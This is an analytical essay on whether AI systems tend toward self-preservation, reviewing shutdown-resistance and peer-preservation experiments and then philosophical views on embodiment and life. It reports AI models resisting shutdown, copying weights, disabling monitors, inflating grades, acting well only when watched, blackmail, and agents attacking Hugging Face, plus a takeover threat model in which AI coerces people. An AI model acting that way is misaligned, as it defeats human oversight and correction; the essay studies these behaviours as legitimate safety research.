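Two other results show how much the wording of the goal matters. In December 2024, Apollo Research reported tests in which OpenAI's o1 had a strongly worded goal and found messages saying that a new model would soon replace it. It tried to copy itself in about 2% of runs. It also tried to disable a monitoring system in about 5% of runs, but in fewer than 1% when Apollo removed the strong wording. Apollo regarded these as tests of what o1 could do, not what it would normally do. A Google DeepMind team later found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared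 when prompts didn't stress the goal's importance, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). The team added that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts.

### Protecting another model

In 2026, researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested whether models would protect other models, a behaviour they call peer-preservation. Fortune (2026) reports that they found it in all seven models they tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. (A later replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, puts the number of models in the original study at eight.)

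In each of the six scenarios, doing the assigned work faithfully would lead to another AI agent's shutdown or deletion. In one, the model grades a year of financial results on the other agent's behalf. The results show consistent losses, so they earn a C under the company's guidelines, which triggers the other agent's shutdown. In another, the model must clear files from a server that holds the other agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The researchers looked for inflated grades, interference with shutdown settings, unauthorised copying of weights, and models that followed the rules only when monitored.

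They also varied the relationship between the two agents. Company files or a memory summary described the other agent as a good collaborator (with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10), a mixed one (5.2) or a poor one (2.1). Models protected good collaborators more often.

The replication tested five of the original models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. It mostly found the same pattern, confirming the direction of the effect but not its size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, their results also differed from those they had published. Google may have changed the model behind its interface in the meantime.

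The replicators then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across four models, they found no significant difference between how often the model protected the human and how often it protected the AI. This counts against the idea that models are loyal to other AI systems in particular.

The connection between peer-preservation and instrumental convergence is less clear. Keeping another agent running would not help a model give an honest grade. The other agent might be useful on later tasks, but this would give the model a reason to protect it only if the model had a goal that extended beyond the present task. The protection could also reflect a rule such as "don't harm those who have helped you." An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling the model that it would never work with the other agent again. If the protection were purely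 instrumental, it should then disappear.

Dawn Song, one of the Berkeley researchers, told Fortune that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of completing tasks or goals. The finding that scheming nearly vanishes without such language therefore doesn't extend to these scenarios. Some models also refused the work openly. Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did so especially often, sometimes saying that shutting down the other agent would be unethical. An open refusal might still interfere with human oversight, but unlike a falsified grade, it lets people know about the disagreement.

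### Five explanations and what they predict

Resistance to shutdown has at least five possible explanations. A model may reason that shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goal. Training may have made it persist with tasks despite obstacles. It may be imitating AI characters in its training data. Its instructions may be unclear. Or it may behave inconsistently, with no stable aim.

| Explanation | If the wording gives shutdown priority | If shutdown becomes permanent | If the goal changes |
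|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning | Resistance falls if allowing shutdown becomes part of the goal | It rises only if the model loses more of what it wants | It stops once the task is finished or a trusted successor will finish it |
| Training pressure | It falls, but some of the habit may remain | It changes little | It is strongest on tasks that resemble the training |
| Imitation | It depends on how closely the scene resembles a story about AI | It rises because the scene is more dramatic | It can occur without a goal |
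| Unclear instructions | It stops | It stays at zero once the priority is clear | It stops if nothing conflicts with shutdown |
| Inconsistent behaviour | It shifts without a clear pattern | It shifts without a clear pattern | Repeated runs still give different results |

More than one of these explanations could be true of the same model. Two of them, instrumental reasoning and unclear instructions, predict such similar results that the maths test can barely distinguish them.

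### Instrumental reasoning and unclear instructions

Gemini complied every time when it had already finished the maths. This is strong evidence that no general wish to stay on was affecting its behaviour in this test. The result fits the unclear-instructions explanation, since no unfinished task conflicted with the shutdown. It also fits instrumental reasoning, since staying on would no longer have helped with the task.

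In the comments on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, one of them distinguishes narrow instrumental convergence, in which a model resists shutdown because it would stop the task the model has just received, from a general tendency toward self-preservation that training has instilled and that appears in many situations. The author thinks the narrow kind, together with instruction-following, is enough to explain the results. A commenter replies that the instrumental convergence thesis requires only the narrow kind. On this view, a model that works out the value of staying on afresh in each conversation will still tend to resist shutdown across many tasks, even if no goal carries over from one to the next.

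The commenter is right about the thesis, since the coffee robot has no general wish to survive either. But they also disagree about how easily people could prevent the behaviour, which matters more for safety. The author argues that if a model gets its goals from its instructions, people can add a rule that takes precedence over the task. The commenter doubts that this would work for long, because nobody can list every harmful step that might help with some goal. The author concedes that a general instruction to obey the user's intent might not have stopped the resistance in the maths test, because the user's intent in such a strange situation was unclear to the model.

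Chin reports that models in Palisade's tests resisted shutdown more when they learned that they would never be run again. In the DeepMind version, telling the model that it would be wiped had no effect, but the instructions there had already given shutdown clear priority. So permanence may matter only when the instructions don't clearly prioritize shutdown.

Instrumental reasoning about finishing a few maths problems wouldn't predict the increase that Palisade saw, because once shutdown interrupts the task, the model loses the same number of answers whether or not anyone runs it again later. The increase suggests another cause, perhaps a goal that extends beyond the task or a more dramatic scene that the model associated with stories.

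A more direct test would vary the chance of shutdown and what the model has to give up to avoid it. Suppose a model has ten problems left, each worth one point, and getting around the shutdown would use up the time for two of them. If it did nothing, it would lose one point on average at a 10% chance of shutdown and five at a 50% chance. A model that reasoned well and considered only the task would leave the shutdown mechanism alone in the first case and interfere in the second, because interfering gains points only when the chance is above 20%. A trained habit of removing obstacles might lead a model to interfere in both. None of the experiments described here varied both quantities in this way, so they don't directly test the calculation behind the pursuit claim.

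### Training pressure and imitation

Palisade's researchers suggested that reinforcement learning on maths and coding might contribute to resistance to shutdown. Such training rewards a model mainly for correct final answers, so the model may learn to get around obstacles to those answers, including some of its instructions. In the maths test, this habit could look very much like instrumental reasoning, but a model acting from habit might keep removing obstacles when doing so no longer helped, unlike an agent that weighs its options.

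The large differences between companies' models suggest that training matters, as Chin argues, but they don't show which part of training. To find out, researchers would need to compare copies of the same model with and without reinforcement learning on such tasks. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* reports the closest result, following OLMo-3-7B through three stages of training after its initial training on text. The combined rate of the four kinds of peer-preservation barely changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1. But unauthorised copying fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while behaving well only when monitored rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who checked only for copying would have thought that training had largely solved the problem. However, this result comes from one small model, with 7 billion parameters, and the test concerned its treatment of other agents.

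Imitation could explain why some models wrote about self-preservation as if its importance were obvious. They learned from human writing, which contains many characters who want to survive and many AI systems that fight back. Duke University's *I'm Sorry HAL, I Can't Say That* (2026) gives this as one possible cause of peer-preservation. Another is that safety training teaches models not to cause harm, and they may count deleting another AI system as harm. The open refusals by Claude models seem to fit the second explanation better, since those models objected on ethical grounds.

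A follow-up study by Anthropic in May 2026 provides some indirect evidence for imitation. Anthropic trained Claude on many examples of AI safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems. Claude's blackmail rate in one test fell from 65% to 19%, according to Chin, and newer Claude models are at or near zero on the original blackmail test. Because the training combined stories with statements of principle, the result doesn't show how much the stories contributed. It also doesn't show that other stories caused the blackmail, since training can replace a behavior regardless of its origin.

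Chin thinks the underlying motive remains and will appear in other forms. The same line of research found models tampering with code, helping a user commit fraud, altering transcripts and encouraging a user to share private information. Some of these actions might protect a model's goals, but helping with someone else's fraud doesn't obviously protect them. The findings support the claim that training against one kind of bad behaviour leaves others in place more strongly than the claim that a single motive causes them all.

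Taylor argues that imitation and training pressure could together bring out a power-hungry character. If he is right, a model should sometimes take extra access even when it has no use for it. Developers could test this by offering a model administrator rights that would not help with its task and would take time to accept. An agent with no goal beyond the task should turn them down, while a model playing an ambitious character might take them. The blackmail in the scenario with an equivalent successor looks a little like what Taylor describes, but it concerned survival rather than gaining power.

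### Inconsistent behaviour

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models that go wrong are steadily pursuing the wrong goal or doing something different each time. They usually give a model the same question at least 30 times and divide its average error into two parts:

ERROR = BIAS² + VARIANCE

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

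Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Longer attempts at the same question were also considerably more incoherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate, so harder questions needing more thought was not the only reason. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently almost every time.

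The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget or combining several attempts reduced incoherence. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI systems to cause accidents through unpredictable behaviour more often than they consistently pursue a harmful goal.

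Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. In shutdown tests, this makes any rare misbehaviour count as highly incoherent. If compliance, the correct answer, is scored as 0 and resistance as 1, a model that resists in a proportion *p* of runs has an average score of *p*. With squared error, the squared bias is *p*², the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and the total error is *p*, so error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. It is 0.28 for Grok 4 at a 72% resistance rate and 0.93 for o3 at 7%. A model that attempted a carefully planned takeover in one run out of a hundred would have an error-incoherence of 0.99, but the attempt could still be very dangerous.

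Inconsistency also can't explain the most striking results of the maths test. Three models resisted in around nine out of ten runs under one set of instructions, but two of them almost never did under another. A model acting at random would not respond so reliably to the wording. Inconsistency is a more plausible explanation where rates are intermediate, or where small changes push different models in different directions. In *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, for example, more reasoning effort made Gemini 3 Flash copy a peer model's weights more often, made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often, and had no consistent effect on Kimi K3, the newest model in the replication.

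The Kimi models rarely seemed to misbehave by accident. In 99% of the Kimi K2.5 transcripts with misbehaviour, the model's written reasoning identified a conflict with its instructions and then justified going ahead. GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model, classified the transcripts, and a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its behaviour. But the result would be hard to explain if the model hadn't noticed what it was doing.

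The replication also found that peer-preservation generally became less common as Qwen3.5 models grew from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, although not at every step. Better means-end reasoning would not obviously cause this decline. But in Palisade's tests, the three most capable models resisted shutdown the most. Self-preservation and peer-preservation may therefore have different causes, even if both prevent a shutdown.

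### The Hugging Face incident

All of these experiments used artificial scenarios, but the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face affected a real company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how OpenAI agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, has since written that most of the agents involved were trying to get information about the automated scorer that would judge their work. If she is right, the attack was a means of succeeding at their tasks. She expects that more ambitious agents might try to maintain a hidden deployment of their own inside an AI company, which would be a clear case of self-preservation and resource acquisition.

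Arepo's objection to how people have applied the convergence thesis to the incident has some force, because information about a scorer helps an agent only if it cares about its score, whereas energy or money might help with most final goals. Training pressure could also explain the attacks, since we would expect agents rewarded for high scores to go to great lengths to get them. But Cotra reports that several agents volunteered for experiments that put their own tasks at risk and ended their runs early to help the others. That might be reasonable if an agent's goal were the group's success, but not if it were its own score. To decide between these explanations, investigators would need to know whether the agents would have kept attacking after learning that the information could no longer affect any of their scores.

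## The view that a body changes the costs of subgoals

The cost view, which is the closest to Bostrom's and Omohundro's arguments, is that thick embodiment changes how much an agent gains from each subgoal and what it has to give up for it, but not the agent's final goal. On this view, the convergence thesis already covers agents with bodies, because every agent runs on physical hardware that can fail. The models in the shutdown experiments all ran on servers that people powered and repaired. A robot that has to charge its own battery and replace its own worn parts seems very different, but on the cost view it differs from those models only in degree.

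If an engineer moved the paperclip factory's controller into a walking robot, the controller would still have the goal of making paperclips. It would now have a reason to maintain its battery and knees, but only because it would need them to make paperclips.

### Copies and spare bodies

This view goes back to Bostrom's remark that software able to copy itself or move to other hardware has less reason to protect any one machine. He also imagined a population of agents that swap memories, download skills and rewrite their own personalities. The boundaries between these agents would be unclear, and he suggested that for some purposes it might be better to distinguish them by their final goals than by their bodies or memories. An agent's survival would then largely mean the survival of its final goal.

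Omohundro (2008) expected even a chess-playing robot to try to break into other machines and copy itself. In a 2013 post, he explains that damage usually happens in one place, so an agent with copies in several places is harder to destroy. For similar reasons, he expects agents to harden their hardware and to store their data more than once, with checks for errors.

The effect of losing one copy depends on what the others are doing. If ten copies share the work equally, permanently losing one reduces output by a tenth. If one copy does all the work while nine sit idle as spares, losing the working copy only delays the work until a spare starts. Omohundro points out that a copy is less sure of the others' commitment to the goal than of its own. Suppose work worth 100 remains, and the agent is 95% sure that a spare would pursue the same goal equally well. The agent's destruction would then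 lose an expected 5, compared with 100 if there were no spare.

LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an extreme case, in which the less capable of two AI systems with the same goals destroys itself so that the stronger one can take control. It does this for the same reason an agent would usually preserve itself, which is to make its goals more likely to be achieved. An agent that can copy itself also has more reason to acquire other machines and to protect its goal from errors, because every copy made after an error would inherit that error.

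### Wear

Batteries lose capacity each time they charge, sensors drift, and a spacecraft's solar panels lose roughly 20% to 40% of their output to radiation within ten years. Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar (2026), in *Machines that know they are aging*, point out that the planning software on many autonomous machines does not account for this. They describe an underwater vehicle that has inspected pipelines for two years but still plans each mission as if its hardware were new. Such a machine may attempt tasks it can no longer manage, or it may switch to safe mode far too early and waste the life it has left.

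Chin and colleagues propose software that gives each part of a machine a health score from 1 (fully healthy) to 0 (failed) and plans accordingly. As the scores fall, the machine would use smaller models, plan less far ahead and eventually shut down everything except a few essential functions. They know of no existing system that does all this. The machine would treat its remaining life as something to use up for the mission, although they call part of the design "survival-centric". On this view, a sensible machine would treat its body the same way.

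Maintenance can be worth the time it takes. Suppose a machine earns 1 for every step it works, and after each step there is a 5% chance that it breaks down for good. If it spends 10% of its time on maintenance, it never breaks down. Over 100 steps, it earns 90 with maintenance, compared with an expected 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁹⁹, or about 20, without it.

If the job lasts five steps, the machine earns about 4.5 with or without maintenance. If the job is shorter, it earns more by skipping maintenance and risking a breakdown. The machine's goal and body are the same however long the job lasts, so a fragile body doesn't by itself determine how carefully an agent will look after it.

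Wear can also weaken a machine's reason to resist shutdown. A machine with 100 steps of useful life left would give up as many as 20 of them to avoid a 20% chance of immediate shutdown, while a machine with five steps left would give up at most one. An old machine therefore has little reason to resist being switched off if it can't renew itself. If it can get new parts, it has a strong reason to look for them.

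Having a body also makes it harder for an agent to preserve its goal. Chin and colleagues mention that radiation causes errors in computer memory, and that these errors become more common with heat and age. If an agent stores its goal in that memory, the goal could change by accident. Omohundro calls the utility function the most precious part of a system, and an agent that agreed would want to keep checking its utility function against protected copies.

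Chin and colleagues also warn that their proposal carries a risk: a machine that changes its decisions because of what it infers about its hardware might make important choices that its designers neither expected nor authorized. They want explicit rules for when it may cut back its activities, and human oversight wherever possible. Without these, an operator would find it hard to tell whether a machine that turned down a dive was saving its battery for the mission or protecting itself.

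### Irreplaceability

Suppose the machine in the example has a backup that takes over after each breakdown, so that each breakdown loses only one step. Without maintenance, the machine runs for an average of 20 steps between breakdowns, so it works for 20 of every 21 steps. Over 100 steps it earns about 95, more than the 90 it would earn with maintenance, so it should skip maintenance and let its body break.

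This depends on how quickly the backup can start. Maintenance still yields 90 in every row of the table.

| Steps lost after each breakdown | Expected earnings over 100 steps without maintenance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 |
| 2 | 91 |
| 3 | 87 |
| 10 | 68 |
| All remaining steps (no backup) | 20 |

Whether maintenance is the better choice also depends on what a new body costs. The machine that loses one step per breakdown breaks down nearly five times in 100 steps, so maintenance is better again if each replacement costs more than about 1.1.

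The replaceable machine can be careless with one body only while something else will carry on its work, so it still has a reason to protect its backup. If it lost the backup, it would have to go back to maintenance and would earn 90 instead of 95, so it would give up as much as 5 to keep the backup. If maintenance were impossible, losing the backup would reduce its earnings from 95 to 20, and it would give up as much as 75.

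Putting an AI system in a robot doesn't make the system irreplaceable. As *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) observes in a different argument, software in a robot remains separate from the hardware. A delivery robot whose owner backs up its program every night may be much easier to replace than an experimental program that exists on a single disk. The backup would not include whatever the robot had learned since the last backup, or perhaps how to walk on its own worn joints. Distance can also make a robot harder to replace. If a new deep-sea probe would take a year to arrive, a perfect copy of the old probe's software is of little use for this month's measurements.

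Animals are at the far end of this scale. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) points out that a computer merely stops executing instructions when someone cuts its power, whereas an organism begins to decay when its metabolism stops. A server can often resume once power returns, but an animal that goes without food soon dies. On the cost view, an animal's mistakes therefore have worse consequences, which gives it more reason for caution but not a new kind of reason.

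### Limited reach and speed

A program with internet access can use computing power on another continent almost as easily as in the next room, but a robot has to go and get what it needs. Suppose a robot uses 1 unit of energy for every 100 metres it travels and can carry one power pack at a time, which holds 20 units. Fetching a pack from 500 metres away uses 10 units, there and back, and leaves a gain of 10. Fetching one from a kilometre away leaves no gain, so the robot has no reason to collect packs from that distance or further, however many there are.

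Limited reach therefore makes acquiring resources less attractive but better technology more attractive. If a cart let the robot carry five packs without using extra energy, packs anywhere within 5 kilometres would be worth fetching.

A limit on speed delays what an agent gains by expanding, but delay alone wouldn't make it stop. Bostrom considers an agent that can't expand faster than light and that values future resources less the longer it has to wait for them. Resources it would gain in the distant future are worth almost nothing to it now, but it also cares less about the resources it would use up then. Suppose it values everything 10% less for each step of delay, and a probe that uses up resources worth 2 brings back resources worth 3 one step later. At launch, the return is worth 2.7, so sending the probe is worthwhile. Seen from a thousand steps earlier, both values are tiny, but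 the return is still worth 1.35 times what the probe uses up. The agent might stop expanding if probes came to use up more resources.

Speed matters more when there are competitors. Omohundro expects agents to prefer getting resources early, because they can then use the resources for longer and keep others from taking them. Faster agents would get many resources before a slow robot could, so the robot might do better to trade with them or act through software.

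A body can make self-preservation harder or easier, depending on the kind of body and on what the people nearby can do. A robot is in one place, where a person can walk up and press a switch, and it can't spread itself across several buildings as a program can. But it may have arms, which it could use to push the person's hand away.

### Dependence on energy and parts

Programs on servers also need energy and parts. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts the power demand of a large data centre at tens to hundreds of megawatts. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the most capable AI systems rely on expensive chips from one dominant company. That company relies on another firm's factories, which rely on equipment from several other companies. A rover needs far less, but it may have to find its own energy, whereas people do nearly all the work of keeping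 a language model running.

In January 2026, Cotra described what AI systems would need in order to take over this work. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a group of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Just to keep running, it would have to repair and eventually replace everything it ran on. At first it might make room for more copies by making its code more efficient. Later it would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and construct buildings and power plants. She thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

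Until robots can maintain its hardware, an AI system that killed everyone would cut off its own supplies. Suppose a system values each year of complete control at 10 and each year of working for people at 5, and it looks 40 years ahead. If its hardware would last only five years without people, getting rid of them is worth 50, while working for them is worth 200. Once robots can maintain the hardware, getting rid of people is worth 400, so the system's best plan changes even though its goal hasn't.

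That is only slightly reassuring about the near future, because a system that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive and working, but not to leave them in charge. If the system could force people to keep maintaining its hardware, that would also be worth 400, and it wouldn't need any robots. Cotra accepts that AI systems might manipulate or coerce people into building what they need, and that they might take over the world while still relying on people for important physical work.

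Dependence can also weaken an agent's reason to preserve its goals. Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products. If the paperclip controller ran out of power, it would make no more paperclips. If it agreed to value staples as well in exchange for power, and then spent half its time on each, it would make half as many paperclips as before, which is better by its current goal than making none. An agent with its own power supply would not need to accept this deal.

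### Whether a body also shapes final goals

In all these calculations, the final goal stays fixed while the body changes. The most serious objection to the cost view is that a body may help determine what an agent wants.

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues hold that an embodied agent's fundamental drive is to persist. If they are right, the cost view is wrong to treat survival as a subgoal, because the agent's other goals develop from maintaining itself.

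A robot that learns in a body that wears out will do badly at nearly every task if it neglects its battery, so training will reward it for looking after the battery whatever else it is doing. It might end up valuing a full battery for its own sake, much as people usually eat because they are hungry, not because they have calculated that food will help them finish their work. *Existential Indifference* (2026) raises a similar possibility for any capable AI system, with or without a body. The system might conclude so reliably that continuing to exist is useful that its preference for continuing functions like a final goal.

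Bostrom would expect even an alien to care about food, temperature and injury if it had evolved, but he says an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. On his account, people value survival because of how evolution shaped them, and a body alone would not make a program value it. This is convincing if engineers write the program's goal directly, but less so if the program learns its goals, because training, like evolution, selects some kinds of behaviour over others, and a fragile body affects which kinds succeed.

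To decide between the two views, researchers would need to distinguish an agent that wants to survive for its own sake from one that survives in order to do something else. In *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, Altman (2026) defines the first as maximizing its expected discounted time alive and the second as maximizing expected discounted reward. He points out that the two often behave the same way. In the maintenance example, both would look after the body over 100 steps if there were no backup.

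Altman tries to get around this by fitting a statistical model to records of an agent's behavior and looking for a pattern associated with each kind of goal. He reports that the method correctly classified every agent in his main test, which used simple simulated agents whose goals he already knew. But it wrongly flagged 40% of one group of control agents, and it was only partly resistant to agents that imitated the pattern. It would need much wider testing before anyone could rely on it to identify the goals of a robot that had learned its own.

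Experiments with language models don't settle the matter either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation, both of which put models in sudden crises. It concludes that the studies can't yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler reactions to the scenario. Neither study tested whether a model would take precautions over a long period, which is what maintenance involves.

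A better test would use a situation where the two kinds of agent should behave differently. With a backup that loses only one step, an agent that cares only about its earnings should stop doing maintenance once maintenance takes more than about 5% of its time. If the agent continued when maintenance took 20%, it would earn 80 instead of 95, giving up 15 to protect a body it didn't need. The experimenter could increase the maintenance time further to see how much the agent would give up.

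The agent might just be acting from habit, however. To check this, researchers could train two robots on the same tasks with the same rewards, one in a body that wears out and the other in a body that doesn't. They would then move both into identical bodies with a backup and give them time to learn how well it works. On the cost view, the robots should end up treating their new bodies the same way, because they have the same goal and now face the same costs. If the robot whose first body wore out kept giving up earnings for maintenance, even though it could correctly predict that the backup would take over, that would be evidence that its first body had shaped its goals. While the robots learned about the backup, the researchers would have to avoid rewarding them for either doing maintenance or skipping it, since further rewards could also change their goals.

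## The view that only living bodies have something to preserve

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said of AI systems, "They want to survive like we do." Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) reports that when asked whether Claude has a survival instinct, he instead gave the subgoal argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realize it needs to survive. These claims differ because people want to survive even when they have no task to finish, whereas the coffee robot has a reason to stay on only until the coffee arrives.

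On the cost view, an animal is just an agent that is very hard to replace. Some philosophers and theoretical biologists think instead that animals differ from machines in kind. They argue that only a living thing has to keep itself in existence by its own activity, so only a living thing has something to preserve.

### Metabolism and concern

The philosopher Hans Jonas set out this argument in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A rock persists without doing anything, but an organism constantly has to replace its own matter. The physicist Adam Frank explains in *Why organisms are more than machines* that the atoms in a person's body today are not the ones that will be there in a year. Only the pattern lasts, and only while energy and matter flow through it. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". An organism doesn't depend on any particular atoms, but it needs a continual supply of new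 ones and dies without them.

Jonas compared organisms with a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship. An observer could describe the torpedo as trying to hit the ship, but it exists whether or not its mechanism is running. An organism, he wrote, "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". Jonas thought that the constant threat of failing to keep going gives an organism a concern with existing. A torpedo in storage faces no such threat, and nothing is at stake for it even when it misses the ship.

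In the 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave a more exact account of how organisms rebuild themselves, which they called autopoiesis, or self-making. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and these components must do two things:

1. They continually regenerate the network that produces them.
2. They make the system a distinct unit in the space where it exists.

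The standard example is a single cell. Its metabolism produces the membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism's molecules from drifting apart, so neither would last without the other. The paperclip factory doesn't meet the definition, because its machines produce paperclips rather than more machines or the factory's walls.

A candle flame is a difficult case for Jonas. It draws in air and melts the wax that feeds it, and it stops existing when it stops burning, but hardly anyone thinks it is concerned about going out. Maturana and Varela's definition excludes the flame, since burning doesn't produce wax or a wick. This leaves open why making one's own parts should give rise to concern when merely keeping oneself going does not.

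### From organisms to robots

Varela later helped to found enactive cognitive science, whose followers think that minds grow out of the activity by which organisms keep themselves alive. One of them, Ezequiel Di Paolo, wrote that we can say a robot "cares about what it is doing" only in a figurative sense. The cognitive scientists Froese and Ziemke develop his argument in *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009).

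Froese and Ziemke call a goal intrinsic if the system itself generates it and extrinsic if someone else imposes it. A thermostat's goal is extrinsic, because its designer decided what it should do. They think that adding more machinery doesn't change this. They discuss a robot with two inputs that are supposed to represent hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but only an observer takes them to mean hunger and thirst. If an engineer relabelled them "oil" and "paint", the robot would behave exactly as before.

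Froese and Ziemke argue that an agent needs a loop of perception and action to have a perspective of its own, but that such a loop isn't enough, so adding cameras and limbs to a machine doesn't solve the problem either. They describe a machine's way of existing as "being by being" and an organism's as "being by doing". A robot with a flat battery, for example, is still the same robot. Thick embodiment wouldn't be enough for them, since a rover that maintains itself is still looking after a body that engineers built.

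Froese and Ziemke set two requirements for an artificial agent with goals and a perspective of its own. Its processes must depend on one another for their existence and together sustain the agent under conditions that would otherwise break it down. The agent must also be adaptive, meaning it can regulate itself according to how close it is to breaking down. Without adaptivity, the agent would either exist or not exist, and while it existed, no condition would be better or worse for it than another.

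Neither requirement includes carbon or cells. Varela had already extended the idea to other self-sustaining networks, including the immune system, and Froese and Ziemke leave open whether metabolism is the only way to meet the requirements. However, they think building a robot that fully metabolises would be impractical, and perhaps impossible. So on their account, current machines lack intrinsic goals, but a very different kind of machine might have them.

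They also make two concessions that limit what the argument can show. They accept that meaning doesn't logically have to come from a precarious existence, and suggest judging the claim by how coherent a theory it supports. That may be reasonable for a theory of animal minds, but it is a weak basis for ruling out concern in every machine. They also say that what robots lack might not matter from an engineering perspective, and a torpedo, for example, can sink a ship whether or not it is concerned about anything.

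### A rabbit, a vacuum cleaner and a shutdown script

In a September 2026 article in *The Conversation*, Peter J. Marshall, a professor of psychology and neuroscience, applied a similar argument to the shutdown tests. He compared a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger, a rabbit that runs from a fox and a language model that tampers with a shutdown script.

The rabbit and the model look alike because each does something that lets it continue, but the rabbit also works to stay alive when there is no fox. It breathes, digests, regulates its temperature, repairs its tissues and fights infection. Every few days it rebuilds the lining of its gut from food that the lining absorbs. Marshall views staying alive as this continuing activity rather than as a result of it.

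The models in the tests moved or renamed the script, changed its permissions or replaced it with something harmless. When this worked, they carried on with their maths problems. They didn't begin any new activity to keep themselves running, because the infrastructure people had built around them already did that. Marshall concludes that staying on is different from staying alive, and argues that being switched off is different from dying, which is the irreversible end of the activity that sustains an organism.

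This is a good reason not to infer a will to live from the test results. But Marshall also thinks that an unfinished task may be enough to make a model resist shutdown, which is what a supporter of the convergence thesis would say, and he accepts that this resistance may be dangerous. His argument therefore counts against self-preservation only as a final goal, not as a means to other goals.

A machine does not have to be alive to have an instrumental goal. The vacuum cleaner recharges because its designers worked out that a flat battery would leave the floor dirty. If it could work this out for itself and then look for a socket, it would have an instrumental goal.

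### Whether AI systems are already alive

In *A New Form Of Life* (2026), William Haseltine, a former professor at Harvard Medical School, takes the opposite position to Marshall. He defines life by reproduction, variation, selection and the use of energy from the environment. He argues that AI systems have all four properties and are therefore alive. Some people object that these systems depend on hardware and electricity that humans provide. He answers that viruses depend on cells, and that humans depend on the atmosphere and a food chain.

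He is right that a system can depend on something and still be alive. A rabbit depends on grass, but it uses the grass to build its own body, whereas a language model uses electricity without making any of the chips it runs on. Haseltine's four properties don't include self-production, so he and Marshall could agree on every fact about a data centre and still disagree about whether anything in it was alive.

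Meeting Haseltine's definition of life also wouldn't give an individual system anything to preserve. Variation and selection are features of populations. Influenza viruses meet his definition, but a single virus particle does nothing to avoid destruction. Someone could therefore accept that AI is alive in his sense and still expect a particular program to do nothing to avoid being deleted.

The self-sufficient AI population that Cotra describes would make its own hardware, which would bring it closer to Maturana and Varela's definition. Someone who accepted the enactive argument would then have to consider whether the population had something to preserve, though a single program in it might be as replaceable as a cell in a rabbit's gut lining.

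In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. If he is right, switching off a computer program may not harm it. But the program might still resist being switched off, since a system could choose means to a goal without experiencing anything.

### Natural selection instead of metabolism

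Another argument for the view depends on how organisms evolved, not on how they work. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that natural selection built the goal of survival into the nervous systems of even the simplest animals. Intelligence evolved later as one way to serve that goal, as did horns and claws. AI systems, they argue, never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

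Zador and LeCun apply the same reasoning to dominance. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals, but they live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Male elephants often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans are also intelligent, but the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. According to *The Selfish Machine*, optimists about AI infer from this argument that people might have reason to fear intelligent beings that evolved in a distant galaxy, but not the ones they build themselves.

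This argument can give a different answer from Jonas's. Suppose chemists designed a completely new kind of cell that had to rebuild itself to survive. It would have something to preserve on Jonas's account, even though natural selection had given it no instincts. Conversely, programs that competed for memory in a simulation might evolve ways to avoid deletion without having a metabolism. Marshall also separates the two arguments, pointing out that natural selection makes helpful traits more common over generations but is not an instruction to an individual rabbit to stay alive.

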